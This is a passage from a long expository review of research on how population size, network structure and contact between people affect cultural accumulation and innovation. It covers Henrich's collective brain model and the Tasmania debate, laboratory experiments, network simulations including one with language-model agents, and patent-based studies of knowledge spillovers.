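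Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, made a more serious objection. They argued that bone points were the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make, whereas Henrich's model predicts that the hardest skills are lost first.

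Henrich had suggested that people used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing. If so, they may have lost the whole craft and had no more use for its simplest tool. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to the critique in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016). They left the Tasmanian case for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on it, but they argued that losing one part of a technology can make the rest useless, as arrows are without a bowstring.

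The critique makes Tasmania a much weaker example of lost skills. Researchers also dispute whether the Tasmanians ever fished, because the fish bones in the older deposits may have come from the stomachs of seals. The Tasmanians may never have had boomerangs or many of the other missing tools. Isolation would then have hurt them by preventing them from borrowing other people's inventions. This would still support the view that innovation depends on connections between people, but not Henrich's account of copying.

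### Whether people copy experts

Vaesen and colleagues also questioned the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. In their simulations, larger populations were no more skilled if learners copied only a parent or only the most common behaviour. If learners copied people at random, population size mattered only within a certain range. They cited several studies in which people in small societies learned mainly from their parents.

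Henrich had allowed for this in 2004. If a share *p* of learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents, his formula becomes

change in average skill = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Skill then changes more slowly, but the population needed to maintain it is the same. This version assumes that children lose no skill when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as other learners do, the learners who copy the best person have to maintain the skill level almost by themselves. With an α/β of 7, that takes about 616 of them, or a population of about 1,200 if they are half of all learners. The objection therefore defeats the theory only if hardly anyone learns from experts outside the family.

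Henrich and colleagues argued that people in small societies usually learn in two stages, first from their parents and later from anyone who is clearly better. The Aka, a foraging people of central Africa, told researchers they had learned most skills from their parents. But the same study reported that young men learned from great elephant hunters, and the Aka had recently adopted the crossbow, which could not have spread from parents to children alone. Another study, in the Congo Basin, compared people's food taboos with their parents' and found that people had changed their taboos after age 20 to match those of people outside the family. When people name a parent as their teacher, they may be thinking only of the first stage.

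They also cited Bell's 2015 study of women in Tonga who were learning a difficult weaving technique. The women's skill followed a Gumbel distribution, and Bell's estimates of α and β implied that the technique could decline if the teachers weren't good enough. Tongans had lost it after European contact, and weavers were reconstructing it from a tattered piece in a museum. Bell's study is the most direct evidence for the model's assumptions, although it covers only one craft.

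### From keeping skills to making new ones

In 2016, Muthukrishna and Henrich turned the model into a general theory of innovation with three drivers. The first is sociality, which replaces *N* and depends on how many people an individual can learn from. The second is transmission fidelity, which is high when α is low. Teaching, writing, a longer childhood and simpler ways of doing the same job all raise it. The third is variance, or β. When people copy in more varied ways, most of the variations make things worse, but the group still gains if later learners choose the few that worked.

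In the theory, both accurate copying and deviation can therefore aid innovation. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite a study of 68 countries in which those with more varied values and beliefs were more innovative. They also cite evidence that people start more businesses when unemployment insurance or food stamps protect them if they fail. They warn, however, that too much connection can reduce variety. These studies are suggestive, but starting a business is different from inventing something, and rich countries may have both more varied values and beliefs and more inventors for other reasons.

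Besides recombination, Muthukrishna and Henrich count serendipity and incremental improvement as sources of new ideas. Percy Spencer discovered the principle of the microwave oven by serendipity, when radar equipment melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. Charles Goodyear learned how to harden rubber when he accidentally let some touch a hot stove, but he could see what the accident meant because he already knew about the rubber industry's problems. The incandescent bulb is an example of incremental improvement, since at least 22 people had made one before Edison and Swan. Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that they chose such examples because nobody had compared the three sources in a random sample of inventions.

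The 2004 formula does not include recombination. Each learner copies one person, and all novelty comes from errors and experiments in copying. A link between population size and technology would therefore support the claim that populations maintain and improve skills, but would not show that they do so by combining ideas.

The theory also predicts that able people will do badly without the knowledge their society has built up. In *Why societies vary in their rates of innovation* (2009), Henrich illustrates this with the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who set out in 1860 to cross Australia. On the way back, their supplies ran out beside a creek where local Aboriginal people had plenty of fish and made bread from a fern called nardoo. The explorers couldn't work out how to catch the fish, and they copied the bread but not the method of removing the plant's toxins. Burke and Wills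 both died. The only survivor, John King, lived with the Yantruwanta until a search party found him. The case shows how much ordinary survival depends on learning from others, but it is a poor test of what clever people could invent, because the explorers were starving and had only a few months.

### Clever loners and sociable people

Henrich's best-known argument for the importance of sociality is a thought experiment in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, reproduced in *Book Review*, a post on the blog *Living Ideas*. He imagines two very large prehuman populations, the "Geniuses" and the "Butterflies". Each Genius comes up with a certain invention once in 10 lifetimes and has only one friend to learn from, while each Butterfly comes up with it once in 1,000 lifetimes and has ten friends. Anyone whose friend has the invention learns it half the time. Henrich says 18 percent of the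 Geniuses will end up with it, compared with 99.9 percent of the Butterflies, and concludes that it is better to be social than smart for getting technology.

A formula in his 2009 paper gives the same figures. If ε is a person's chance of making the invention alone, *k* the number of friends, and λ the chance of learning it from a friend who has it, then the share *p* who end up with it is

p = ε + (1 − ε)[1 − (1 − λp)^k]

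The first term covers people who make the invention themselves, and the second covers those who don't but learn it from at least one friend. For the Geniuses, *p* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5*p*, so *p* is 0.1/0.55, or 18 percent. For the Butterflies, nearly every friend has the invention, so the chance of learning it from none of the ten is about one half to the power of ten, or one in a thousand.

Henrich changes cleverness and sociality at the same time. The same formula can show what happens when each changes alone:

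| Friends | Invent once in 10 lifetimes | Invent once in 1,000 lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 48% | 6% |
| 3 | 81% | 76% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Clever people with ten friends do at least as well as the Butterflies. Cleverness makes a ninetyfold difference among people with one friend, but almost none among those with ten. The change comes at around two friends. People have a one-in-two chance of learning an invention from each friend, so beyond that point it passes on average to more than one new person and spreads by itself.

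The formula measures how widely one invention spreads, not how often people invent. In a very large population, somebody is almost certain to make the invention, so only its spread is in doubt. Suppose instead that each population has 10,000 people and the invention is a thousand times harder. The chance that anyone makes it in a lifetime is then 63 percent among the clever people and 1 percent among the others, so the others would usually have no invention to pass on to their friends.

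Henrich included this condition in his 2009 paper by assuming that the chance of invention is not too small relative to the number of potential inventors. Within that limit, his argument explains why a society can fail to use a good idea that some of its members already have. Cleverness still matters for very difficult inventions, although a population a hundred times larger would make up for inventors a hundred times less able.

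### Toolkits on islands and continents

Islands are a good place to test the theory because the sea limits how much people can learn from outsiders. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific societies around the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tool and the working parts in each. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has 16. They also rated each society's contact with other islands as high or low, according to RDocumentation's description of their data.

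Larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. But ten societies are a small sample, and one of them, Hawaii, had about 275,000 people. Dwight Read disputed the result in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012), arguing that neither the Oceanic nor the Tasmanian data support Henrich's model.

Mark Collard, who co-wrote the 2016 critique, had earlier found evidence for the theory. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), he and his colleagues studied 40 small societies that farmed or herded. Population size accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39 percent of the variation in their total number of parts. Neither result depended on how often the food supply was likely to fail.

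Studies of hunter-gatherers have mostly found no such link. Vaesen and colleagues listed eight studies that had tested population size against at least one other explanation, and only the two above supported population size. In four of the other six, toolkits were related only to environmental risk. When a failed hunt could mean starvation, people seem to make more specialised and reliable tools. Henrich's own comparison of foragers fits this explanation, since Arctic foragers had the most complex tools on average.

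Henrich and colleagues replied that several of the negative studies had used the same or very similar data, and that one contained no empirical test. They objected mainly that these studies had relied on census figures. Hunter-gatherers on a continent borrow from neighbouring groups, so the number of people who share ideas may be far larger than the group itself. Prehistoric hunters in Texas, for instance, might have found it useful to invent the bow and arrow, but they got it from outside the region.

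This is a fair criticism of the negative studies, but it also makes the theory harder to test. Unless researchers measure contact separately, they can explain any small group's complex tools by saying the group must have learned from others. Kline and Boyd did measure contact, but only in two categories.

The positive results also have other possible explanations. In Kremer's model better technology supports more people, so complex fishing gear could be a cause of a large population as well as a result of it. Henrich acknowledged in 2004 that skill and population affect each other. Vaesen and colleagues add that larger societies have more specialists, who can master harder crafts because they spend more time practising. Specialisation would explain the link between population and tools even if nobody copied the most skilled person.

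In 2023, *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* still described the population hypothesis as prominent but highly debated. It noted the suggestion that population size may predict toolkit complexity better among food producers than among hunter-gatherers.

### Groups in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can decide how many people each participant learns from, which rules out reverse causation. Henrich and colleagues complained that the 2016 critique had ignored such experiments, and they cited three studies that supported the theory.

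Kempe and Mesoudi (2014) gave people a jigsaw puzzle. Each participant first saw either one or three puzzles partly finished by the previous generation of participants. Over the generations, the number of pieces placed rose among those who saw three puzzles but not among those who saw one.

Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) let participants learn from either one person or five. In the first experiment, participants used image-editing software to recreate a picture. Over ten generations, they became steadily better only when they had five people to learn from. The second experiment began with people who had been trained to tie difficult knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but it fell faster and further when each learner had only one person to copy, a decline like the one Henrich had proposed for Tasmania.

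Participants with five models learned most from the best one but also took techniques from the next best. This is better evidence for recombination than any toolkit study provides, because the researchers knew which solutions each person had seen.

Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game. They showed every group how to make a simple tool that earned little and a complex one that earned more. Small groups were much more likely to lose the complex tool and fall back on the simple one. *Complexity and technological evolution* (2017) points out that the experiment tests whether groups can keep a complex technology, not whether they develop increasingly complex ones.

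These groups are tiny compared with real societies, but in Henrich's formula, going from one person to five has the same effect as going from 1,000 to 5,000, because both multiply *N* by five. A bigger weakness is that participants had minutes to learn skills that would take years in real life, and could see at once whose work was best.

Other experiments, such as Caldwell and Millen (2010), have found no link between group size and skill. Henrich and colleagues attributed Caldwell and Millen's result to an easy task, since more examples add little when one good example is enough to learn from. The explanation agrees with the theory, in which α is small for easy skills, but they offered it after seeing the result.

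Fay and colleagues (2019) reported a stronger contrary result in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*. They had 543 people make paper planes after seeing planes by one, two or four earlier participants. Those who saw more planes had better ones available to copy, as the theory predicts. But flight distances improved over the generations only among people who had seen one person's planes, and people who worked alone improved about as much through repeated attempts.

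Fay and colleagues suggest that participants struggled to keep several planes in mind, so they became worse at picking out and copying the best one. Henrich's formula leaves out this difficulty because it assumes that every learner can find the best person, however large the group. The task may also matter. Someone who sees three half-finished copies of the same jigsaw can use a different corner from each, but a wing from one paper plane may not work with the nose of another.

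## How the shape of a network affects innovation, from 2007

Learning from more people helps only while they have different things to teach. Muthukrishna and Henrich warned that too much connection can reduce variety, and researchers in management studies and psychology had already explained how. If everyone can see the best answer so far, everyone copies it. The other answers disappear, including some that were worse at the time but would have led to better ones. Researchers call this a trade-off between exploration (trying something new) and exploitation (using what already works).

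Suppose a design has two features, each either old or new. The all-old version scores 5, the all-new version scores 8, and either mixture scores 3. Someone who starts with the all-old version, changes one feature at a time and keeps only improvements will never reach the all-new version. The all-old version is a *local peak*, better than anything one step away but not the best possible. Someone who starts from a mixture might reach the all-new version, unless she sees a neighbour's all-old version first and copies it.

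### Lines, rings and full connection

David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated how a network's shape affects innovation in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). Each of 100 agents had a string of 20 zeros and ones that represented a solution to a shared problem. In each round, an agent copied the best string among its neighbours in the network if it scored higher than the agent's own. Otherwise, the agent changed one of its own digits at random and kept the change if its score rose.

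On a complex problem with many local peaks, the fully connected agents improved fastest but soon all had the same string and stopped improving. Agents arranged in a line, each with at most two neighbours, improved more slowly but ended up with better solutions. A good string needed up to 99 rounds to travel the length of the line, and meanwhile agents further along kept improving their own. On a simple problem with only one peak, full connection was better because the agents could not get stuck on a lower peak by converging. It could also be better on a complex problem if the group had little time.

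In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (2008), Mason, Jones and Goldstone found a similar pattern among people. Participants guessed numbers and saw their neighbours' guesses and scores as well as their own. When scores had a single peak, fully connected groups found it fastest. When there were several peaks, small-world networks, which have mostly local links and a few long-range ones, did best. When the highest score lay in a narrow range that was easy to miss, groups did best if people were linked only to those near them. In another experiment, members of a group tended to settle on the same answer even though another was equally good.

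### Two lines of discovery

In these studies every answer was available from the start, whereas real inventions often depend on earlier ones. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, built this dependence into a computer game. They had 144 students in Montpellier try to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. Each player started with six ingredients and combined three at a time, with repeats allowed, which made 56 possible remedies. Two of the 56 also produced a new ingredient, A1 or B1. Players could use A1 to discover A2 and then A3, or B1 to discover B2 and then B3. To get further, they had to combine A3 with B3.

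The students played in groups of six, with 12 groups in each condition, and each student had 72 attempts. In the fully connected groups, everyone saw the other five players' remedies and scores after every attempt. Each partly connected group was split into three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts players saw only their partner's work. After that, one player at a time visited another pair for three attempts and then returned to their own pair.

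| Groups that discovered | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| B3 | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

All seven groups that found both ingredients then combined them. If the network made no difference, the chance that all seven were partly connected would be about 1 in 440.

The fully connected groups were ahead at first. Players usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery, so the whole group moved along one line together. Starting the other line then meant lower scores for a while, which players had little reason to accept because their pay depended on their own total score. On average, these groups produced their best remedy after only 35 attempts. If progress on one line had not hindered progress on the other, about two of the 12 groups should have found both A3 and B3.

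Separation did not guarantee variety either. If three pairs each choose a line at random, they will all choose the same one a quarter of the time, or in three groups out of 12 on average, and this happened in three groups. In two others, the pairs started on different lines, but the less successful pairs switched once they saw a better remedy, so the group lost one of its lines.

The experiment shows that full connection can prevent recombination, but Derex and Boyd chose a game in which progress required recombination. They also made copying easy. A player could click on an ingredient to see how to make it, so a pair never lost what it had learned. In the collective brain theory, such losses are the main reason small groups do badly.

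### Camps in the Philippines

Migliano, Battiston and colleagues (2020), in *Hunter-gatherer multilevel sociality accelerates cumulative cultural evolution*, simulated a similar discovery process on real social networks. The networks came from the Agta, a hunter-gatherer people in the Philippines. For a month, adults wore wireless sensors that recorded every hour who was within three metres of whom. The researchers mapped one network of 53 adults in seven forest camps and another of 37 in three coastal camps. People met others in their own camp most often, but visits and friendships also linked the camps.

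The discoveries themselves were simulated. In each round, the program picked one person at random and a partner whom that person often met, and the two combined three medicinal plants. As in the Montpellier game, there were two lines of discovery to join. Migliano and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times under each of three rules about who received a new discovery:

| Who learns of a discovery | Rounds needed, forest | Rounds needed, coast |
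|---|---|---|
| Everyone (fully connected) | 510 | 699 |
| All the discoverers' contacts | 177 | 517 |
| Only their close kin | 61 | 99 |

Sharing only with kin was fastest because different families could pursue different lines of discovery. This rule was chosen because hunter-gatherers pass on much of their knowledge of medicinal plants within families. Links between camps became more important as the discoveries advanced. In the forest network, pairs from different camps made 31 percent of the A1 discoveries but 48 percent of the final combinations.

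The simulation stopped as soon as two people joined the lines, so it measured how quickly someone makes a discovery but not how long the discovery takes to reach everyone else. Sharing only with kin would presumably slow that spread. The agents also copied perfectly and forgot nothing.

It is also uncertain whether neighbouring camps would stay different for long. For *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates* (2014), Hill, Wood and colleagues interviewed Ache hunter-gatherers in South America and Hadza hunter-gatherers in East Africa about their contact with people in other bands. In a given year, two randomly chosen adults of the same sex had a 5 to 29 percent chance of interacting, depending on the kind of interaction. Derex and Boyd think such frequent contact probably keeps the bands of one people from developing very different technologies, and that the benefits are more likely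 to come from contact between different peoples.

### How much separation is best

Separation has a disadvantage when copying is imperfect. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, simulated 600 people who could lose complex skills through copying errors. Each invention made two more possible, forming a branching tree. To improve an invention at complexity level *C*, a person had to know roughly *C*^*r* different items. If *r* is 1, the earlier steps on the same branch are enough. If *r* is 1.6, improving an invention at level 5 takes 13 items, so at least eight must come from other branches.

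Of the four arrangements they compared, the best depended on *r*:

| Value of *r* | Best arrangement |
|---|---|
| 1 | One group of 600 |
| 1.3 | Five groups of 120 |
| 1.6 | Ten groups of 60 |

Sixty groups of ten were never the best arrangement because they could not hold on to complex skills. More frequent visits between groups also made separation less useful, since the groups became alike.

The population theory and the case for separation are therefore compatible. Large, connected populations are better at keeping skills, and partly separated ones are better at producing new combinations if those combinations need varied parts. But the model assumes a value for *r*, which nobody has measured for real technologies. Derex and colleagues suggest that Europe's division into many states may have helped it during the Industrial Revolution, because the states tried different things while ideas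 still crossed borders. They acknowledge that many other causes probably contributed.

### When more connection helps

The case for separation depends on people copying whoever is doing best. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) compared that rule with copying the most common answer among one's contacts. Poorly connected networks did better when agents copied the best performer, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, but well-connected networks did better when agents copied the most common answer. This is probably because one agent's success no longer spreads to the whole group at once, so variety survives even when everyone is connected. On complex tasks, the groups that did best copied the most common answer among a small sample of agents.

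The students in Montpellier mostly copied success, but they could see exact scores. Scientists choosing a research topic can't look up how much each topic will yield, and may follow the crowd instead. If they do, full connection could do less harm than it did in the game.

The effect of a network's shape also depends on the kind of problem. In an experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012), people searched a map for the most rewarding spot, and better-connected groups did better even though the map had many peaks. Derex and Boyd point out that a player could reach any spot on that map in one move, so a lucky guess could free a whole group from a local peak. In their own game, nobody could reach B3 in one move.

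The same network can have opposite effects on different parts of one task. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) had networks of 16 people work on a complex problem. Clustered networks, where people's contacts were mostly in contact with one another too, gathered a wider range of facts but came up with a narrower range of theories than the others. Close-knit clusters therefore don't always preserve variety, since people inside a cluster see one another's answers.

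### The paradox of diversity

People who know different things have more to combine, but they may not understand one another. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, 2021) describes this paradox with a model in which each person has a fixed learning capacity *b* and there are *M* fields of knowledge. A specialist reaches skill *b* in one field. Someone who studies every field reaches only *b*/*M* in each but shares some knowledge with everybody. Two people can work together only if their knowledge overlaps. Specialisation therefore raises skill but makes coordination harder.

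In the earlier example, each person can master five ideas. If people choose their five at random from twenty ideas, any two of them have an 81 percent chance of sharing at least one. With forty ideas, the chance falls to 51 percent. The burden of knowledge therefore makes collaboration harder as well as more necessary.

Diversity can also offset the sameness that dense networks produce. Baumann, Czaplicka and Rahwan (2024), in *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning*, simulated agents with different skills. On simple tasks, diversity always made the group perform worse. On complex tasks, it helped in dense networks but hurt in sparse ones, perhaps because sparse networks already preserve enough variety.

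Schimmelpfennig and colleagues expect that small teams can easily become too connected, while cities and countries usually have too few connections. In a country of millions, each person knows only a tiny fraction of the others. The experiments with six or 16 people are therefore better evidence about how to organise a laboratory than about whether a whole society should have fewer connections.

### Networks of artificial agents

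Eleni Nisioti and colleagues tested the same idea on artificial agents in *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation* (2022). The agents learned through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. They combined items to make new ones and shared records of their attempts with their neighbours. One task had a single line of discovery, another required merging two lines, and in a third only one of many lines led to the best result. On the harder tasks, agents did best in a network whose links changed over time, so that they worked in small clusters and occasionally visited others. Sharing was less useful in the task with a single line of discovery.

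In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024), Nisioti and colleagues repeated the comparison with language models playing *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players combine items such as earth and water to make new ones. Groups with changing links again outperformed fully connected groups, which makes it less likely that the human results came only from a quirk of human psychology. However, the models were much weaker than today's, and their training had already covered what earth and water might make. Copies of one model also have the same training, so separating them may preserve less variety than separating people does.

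A more recent simulation, *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (2025), used simple agents instead of language models. It first varied the number of links between agents, before adding algorithms that mediate what they learn. More links always raised the level of development the group reached but reduced the number of different traits it invented. The average payoff was highest at an intermediate number of links. An earlier model, *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, also found that better-connected groups became more proficient in fewer traits. There, proficiency rose suddenly once agents had about five contacts each. The best network therefore depends partly on whether a group wants to perfect a few technologies or invent many.

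## Studies of inventors meeting, moving and dying, 1993 to 2025

Laboratory groups and simulated agents work on problems that researchers set. To find out whether contact also helps real inventors, economists need to know who learned from whom, but most conversations leave no record. Patents are a partial substitute, because each American patent lists related earlier patents. If an engineer in Boston cites a patent held by another Boston firm, she may have picked up the idea locally. Economists call it a knowledge spillover when others use an inventor's knowledge without paying for it.

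### Citations between neighbours

Inventors in the same industry often live in the same place. Chip designers in Silicon Valley would often cite one another even if they never spoke, because so many chip patents come from there. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, allowed for this with matched controls. For each patent that cited an earlier one, they found another patent of similar date in the same technology class that did not cite the earlier patent. The share of controls from the same place as the cited patent showed how many matches to expect from industry location alone. Citing patents came from the same place as the cited patent more often than the controls did, most clearly within metropolitan areas, although the difference faded with time.

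Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005), in *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers*, objected that the technology classes were too broad. One class can contain several specialities, each concentrated in a different city, so a control from the right class but the wrong speciality makes the industry look less clustered than it is. When they chose controls from much narrower subclasses and required each control to share a subclass with the cited patent too, the local effect within the United States disappeared.

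Their main result relied on only 2,122 controls. In *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2019) repeated both methods on far larger samples. The table shows the share of citing patents, and of controls, from the same metropolitan area as the cited patent.

| Year of cited patent | Citing patents | Controls, broad class | Controls, strictest match |
|---|---|---|---|
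| 1976 | 8.1% | 3.5% | 7.3% |
| 1986 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 5.9% |
| 1996 | 11.9% | 4.5% | 8.1% |
| 2006 | 14.1% | 5.4% | 9.4% |

Thompson and Fox-Kean were right about patents from 1976, since the remaining gap of 0.7 percentage points could be due to chance. From 1986 onwards the gap is too large to be due to chance, and it grew during the decades when email and the internet should have made distance matter less. California accounts for much of the growth. Among patents that cited Californian patents from 2006, 37 percent were themselves Californian, compared with 23 percent of the strictest controls. The gap also grew in the rest of the country, but by less.

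With the strictest method, fewer than half of the citations had a control, but Kwon and colleagues compared those controls with all the citing patents. Close controls are probably easier to find in crowded fields, which also tend to be geographically clustered. If so, the method understates the local effect.

Thompson (2006), in *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*, avoided having to choose controls by comparing inventors' own citations with those that patent examiners added to the same patent. Examiners have no reason to favour the inventor's neighbours. American inventors' citations were 25 percent more likely than the examiners' to match the patent's state or metropolitan area. This is good evidence that inventors know more about work done nearby, but it doesn't show that they learned of it by meeting anyone, or that they would have invented less without it.

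### Patents and the size of cities

People in a large city have more people to meet, so they should invent more per person if contact matters. Researchers test this with the formula

patents = constant × population^β

If the exponent β is 1, patents grow in proportion to population. *On the scaling of functional spaces, from smart cities to cloud computing* (2016) reproduces a common estimate for American cities, 1.27. At that value, a city with twice the population produces 2.4 times the patents, or 21 percent more per person. The number of possible pairs of people grows much faster, with an exponent of nearly 2, so most of the additional pairs add no patents.

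Bettencourt, Lobo and Strumsky (2007) examined whether networks of co-inventors explain the pattern in American metropolitan areas. They found that the structure of an area's network was only weakly related to patenting and could not account for the higher rates. They also found that research establishments and creative jobs grow faster than population. Large cities may therefore produce more patents per person because a larger share of their residents do research, even if each researcher gains nothing from the city's size. But researchers may have moved there because they expected to gain from it.

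The exponent also varies widely between countries. It is about 1.53 for India in *Urban geography and scaling of contemporary Indian cities*, which groups cities by size because some had no patents in certain years. *Tomography of scaling* (2019) reports 1.35 for the United States and about 1 or slightly less for Britain. It also finds that a single power law may not describe cities across the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

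In England and Wales, whether patents rise faster than population depends on how cities are defined. Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2015), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, drew city boundaries in more than 20,000 ways, using different thresholds for population density and commuting. Patents rose faster than population when they included every town of more than 10,000 people, but when they raised the minimum to 50,000, they could no longer rule out that patents rose in proportion to population. Some cities of more than 180,000 people had no patents in a decade. The places with the most patents for their size were university towns and corporate centres such as Cambridge, Guildford and Newbury, where Vodafone has its headquarters.

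*Urban Scaling Laws* (2024), a review of the field, adds that the choice of statistical method can change the exponent, and that the formula ignores connections between cities. An inventor in Cambridge can take a train to London, so city size is a poor measure of how many people an inventor can learn from. Better evidence comes from events that changed who met whom.

### When the saloons closed

In the early twentieth century, many American men spent much of their free time in saloons. Some saloons served a single trade, with names such as "Mechanics' Exchange", and men from rival firms went there to talk about work. The most common occupations among inventors in 1910 included machinist, carpenter and painter, so inventors were often saloon customers.

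*Bar Talk* (Andrews 2021) used alcohol prohibition to estimate how much conversations in saloons contributed to invention. Many states banned alcohol at different times before national prohibition in 1920. A state ban changed little in counties that had already closed their saloons, while counties that had chosen to keep theirs lost them all at once. Andrews compared the two groups before and after each ban, using counties whose local laws and votes on alcohol had been consistent, which made a change in local attitudes an unlikely explanation for the result.

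Before the bans, patenting followed parallel trends in the two groups of counties. Afterward, it fell by 8 to 18 percent in the formerly wet counties relative to the dry ones. In the main sample, the rate fell by 3.7 patents per million residents from a base of 24. Patenting recovered within four to six years, as people found new places to meet. Two years after these estimates were published, *Bar Talk* (Andrews 2023) put the fall at 13 to 35 percent.

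Patenting by women, who rarely went to saloons, hardly fell under prohibition, as it probably would have if the cause were something broader, such as a weaker economy. The overall decline was larger where there had been more bartenders per person and smaller where men could meet in barbershops instead. Failed statewide votes on prohibition had no effect, and neither did laws that required schools to teach the evils of alcohol. This suggests that closing the saloons mattered more than the public opposition to alcohol behind it.

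The study is weaker on the size of the effect, which varies widely with the choice of counties and method, and on collaborators, where its two versions conflict. In 2021 Andrews reported that experienced inventors in wet counties became less likely to work with their old partners and relatively more likely to work with new ones. In 2023 he reported that they kept working with old partners at similar rates and struggled to find new ones. In both versions, inventors moved into different technologies, as would be expected if the people they talked to affected what they invented.

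### Silicon Valley by smartphone

Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022), in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, measured meetings more directly. They used smartphone location records from September 2016 to November 2017 to identify about 51,500 people who worked at patenting firms within 50 miles of Stanford University. They counted a meeting when people from two firms were in the same place at the same time. Many of these meetings happened in coffee shops, bars, schools and doctors' waiting rooms, according to the UCLA Anderson Review.

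Firms whose workers met more often also cited each other's patents more often. But people arrange to meet those they want to learn from, so interest in another firm's work could explain both the meetings and the citations. Atkin and colleagues therefore looked at meetings between the firms' neighbours. Suppose a chip design firm is next to a law firm, and a software company across the valley is next to a clinic. If the lawyers and the clinic's staff often cross paths, the reason is probably the layout of roads, homes and cafés, which also brings the chip designers and programmers together. The study used only the variation in meetings between firms that their neighbours' meetings predicted. It took neighbours only from industries that neither cite nor supply each other, and excluded encounters within five kilometres of either office.

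They estimate that removing a quarter of all meetings would reduce citations between these workplaces by about 8 percent. If a quarter of office workers stayed at home, meetings would fall by 17 percent and citations by 5.2 percent. In both cases, citations fall by about a third as much as meetings, so meetings contribute to citations, but most citations would occur without them.

Phone data can't show whether two people in the same café spoke to each other. The study compares different pairs of workplaces rather than following the same pair before and after its workers met. More citations don't necessarily mean more inventions, because a chance conversation might only make an engineer aware of a patent that she then has to cite.

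### Flights, surnames and video calls

Cheaper and faster flights make it easier for people who live far apart to meet. Christian Catalini, Christian Fons-Rosen and Patrick Gaulé found that American chemists at the two ends of a route wrote roughly 50 percent more papers together after Southwest, a low-cost airline, began flying it. Stefan Pauly and Fernando Stipanicic studied the arrival of jet aircraft. Between 1951 and 1966, travel times between American cities more than 2,000 kilometres apart fell by about 41 percent, and they estimate that faster travel explains a third of the increase in citations between distant places over the period.

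Airlines choose routes where they expect traffic, so a new flight between two cities could be a result of their growing links rather than the cause. This objection applies less to the jet study, because jets cut travel times most on long routes for technical reasons. Henrich told Patel, in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, that direct flights still increase the flow of ideas between cities that the internet already connects. He suggested that people need to build trust in person before they share ideas, especially with someone from a different culture, but said he could not fully explain why the internet had not produced more innovation.

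The variety of people in a place may matter as much as the number of meetings. Max Posch, Jonathan Schulz and Henrich measured this variety by the diversity of surnames in American counties between 1850 and 1940, assuming that families with different names tend to bring different knowledge and habits. Diverse counties might simply have been prosperous ones that attracted migrants, so the researchers used only the part of each county's diversity that they could predict from the timing of national immigration waves and from which places were drawing newcomers at the time. Counties with more diverse surnames produced more and better patents.

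This fits the collective brain theory, in which variety is one of the three drivers of innovation. But surnames don't show whether neighbours ever spoke to each other. Immigrants could also have raised a county's patenting because some were skilled inventors, even if nobody combined any ideas.

Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu compared teams in one place with teams spread over several, using about 20 million scientific papers and 4 million patents. In 2023 they reported that remote teams were less likely to produce breakthroughs, which they defined as work that later authors cite without also citing the older work it drew on. People in remote teams more often shared technical tasks, while those in one place were more likely to come up with the idea together. However, teams choose how to work, and a project may use distant specialists because its central idea is already settled.

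Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav removed that choice by randomly assigning pairs of people to meet in person or by video. The video pairs thought of fewer ideas but were no worse at picking the best one. They found the same drop in ideas among nearly 1,500 engineers at a company with offices in five countries. Brucks and Levav attributed the drop to people's attention wandering less when they stare at a screen. If they are right, part of the benefit of meeting in person does not come from recombining what two people know.

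### Stars who died and scientists whom the Nazis dismissed

Contact with an exceptional person may be worth more than contact with an average one. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang tested this in 2010 using the sudden deaths of 112 eminent life scientists who were still active. After a scientist died, their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. Andrews points out that the scientist had accounted for only about 2 percent of the co-authors' collaborative relationships.

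The loss was greater for co-authors who worked on problems similar to the star's, but not noticeably greater for those at the same university than for those elsewhere. The stars seem to have supplied ideas that nearby colleagues in other specialities could not replace.

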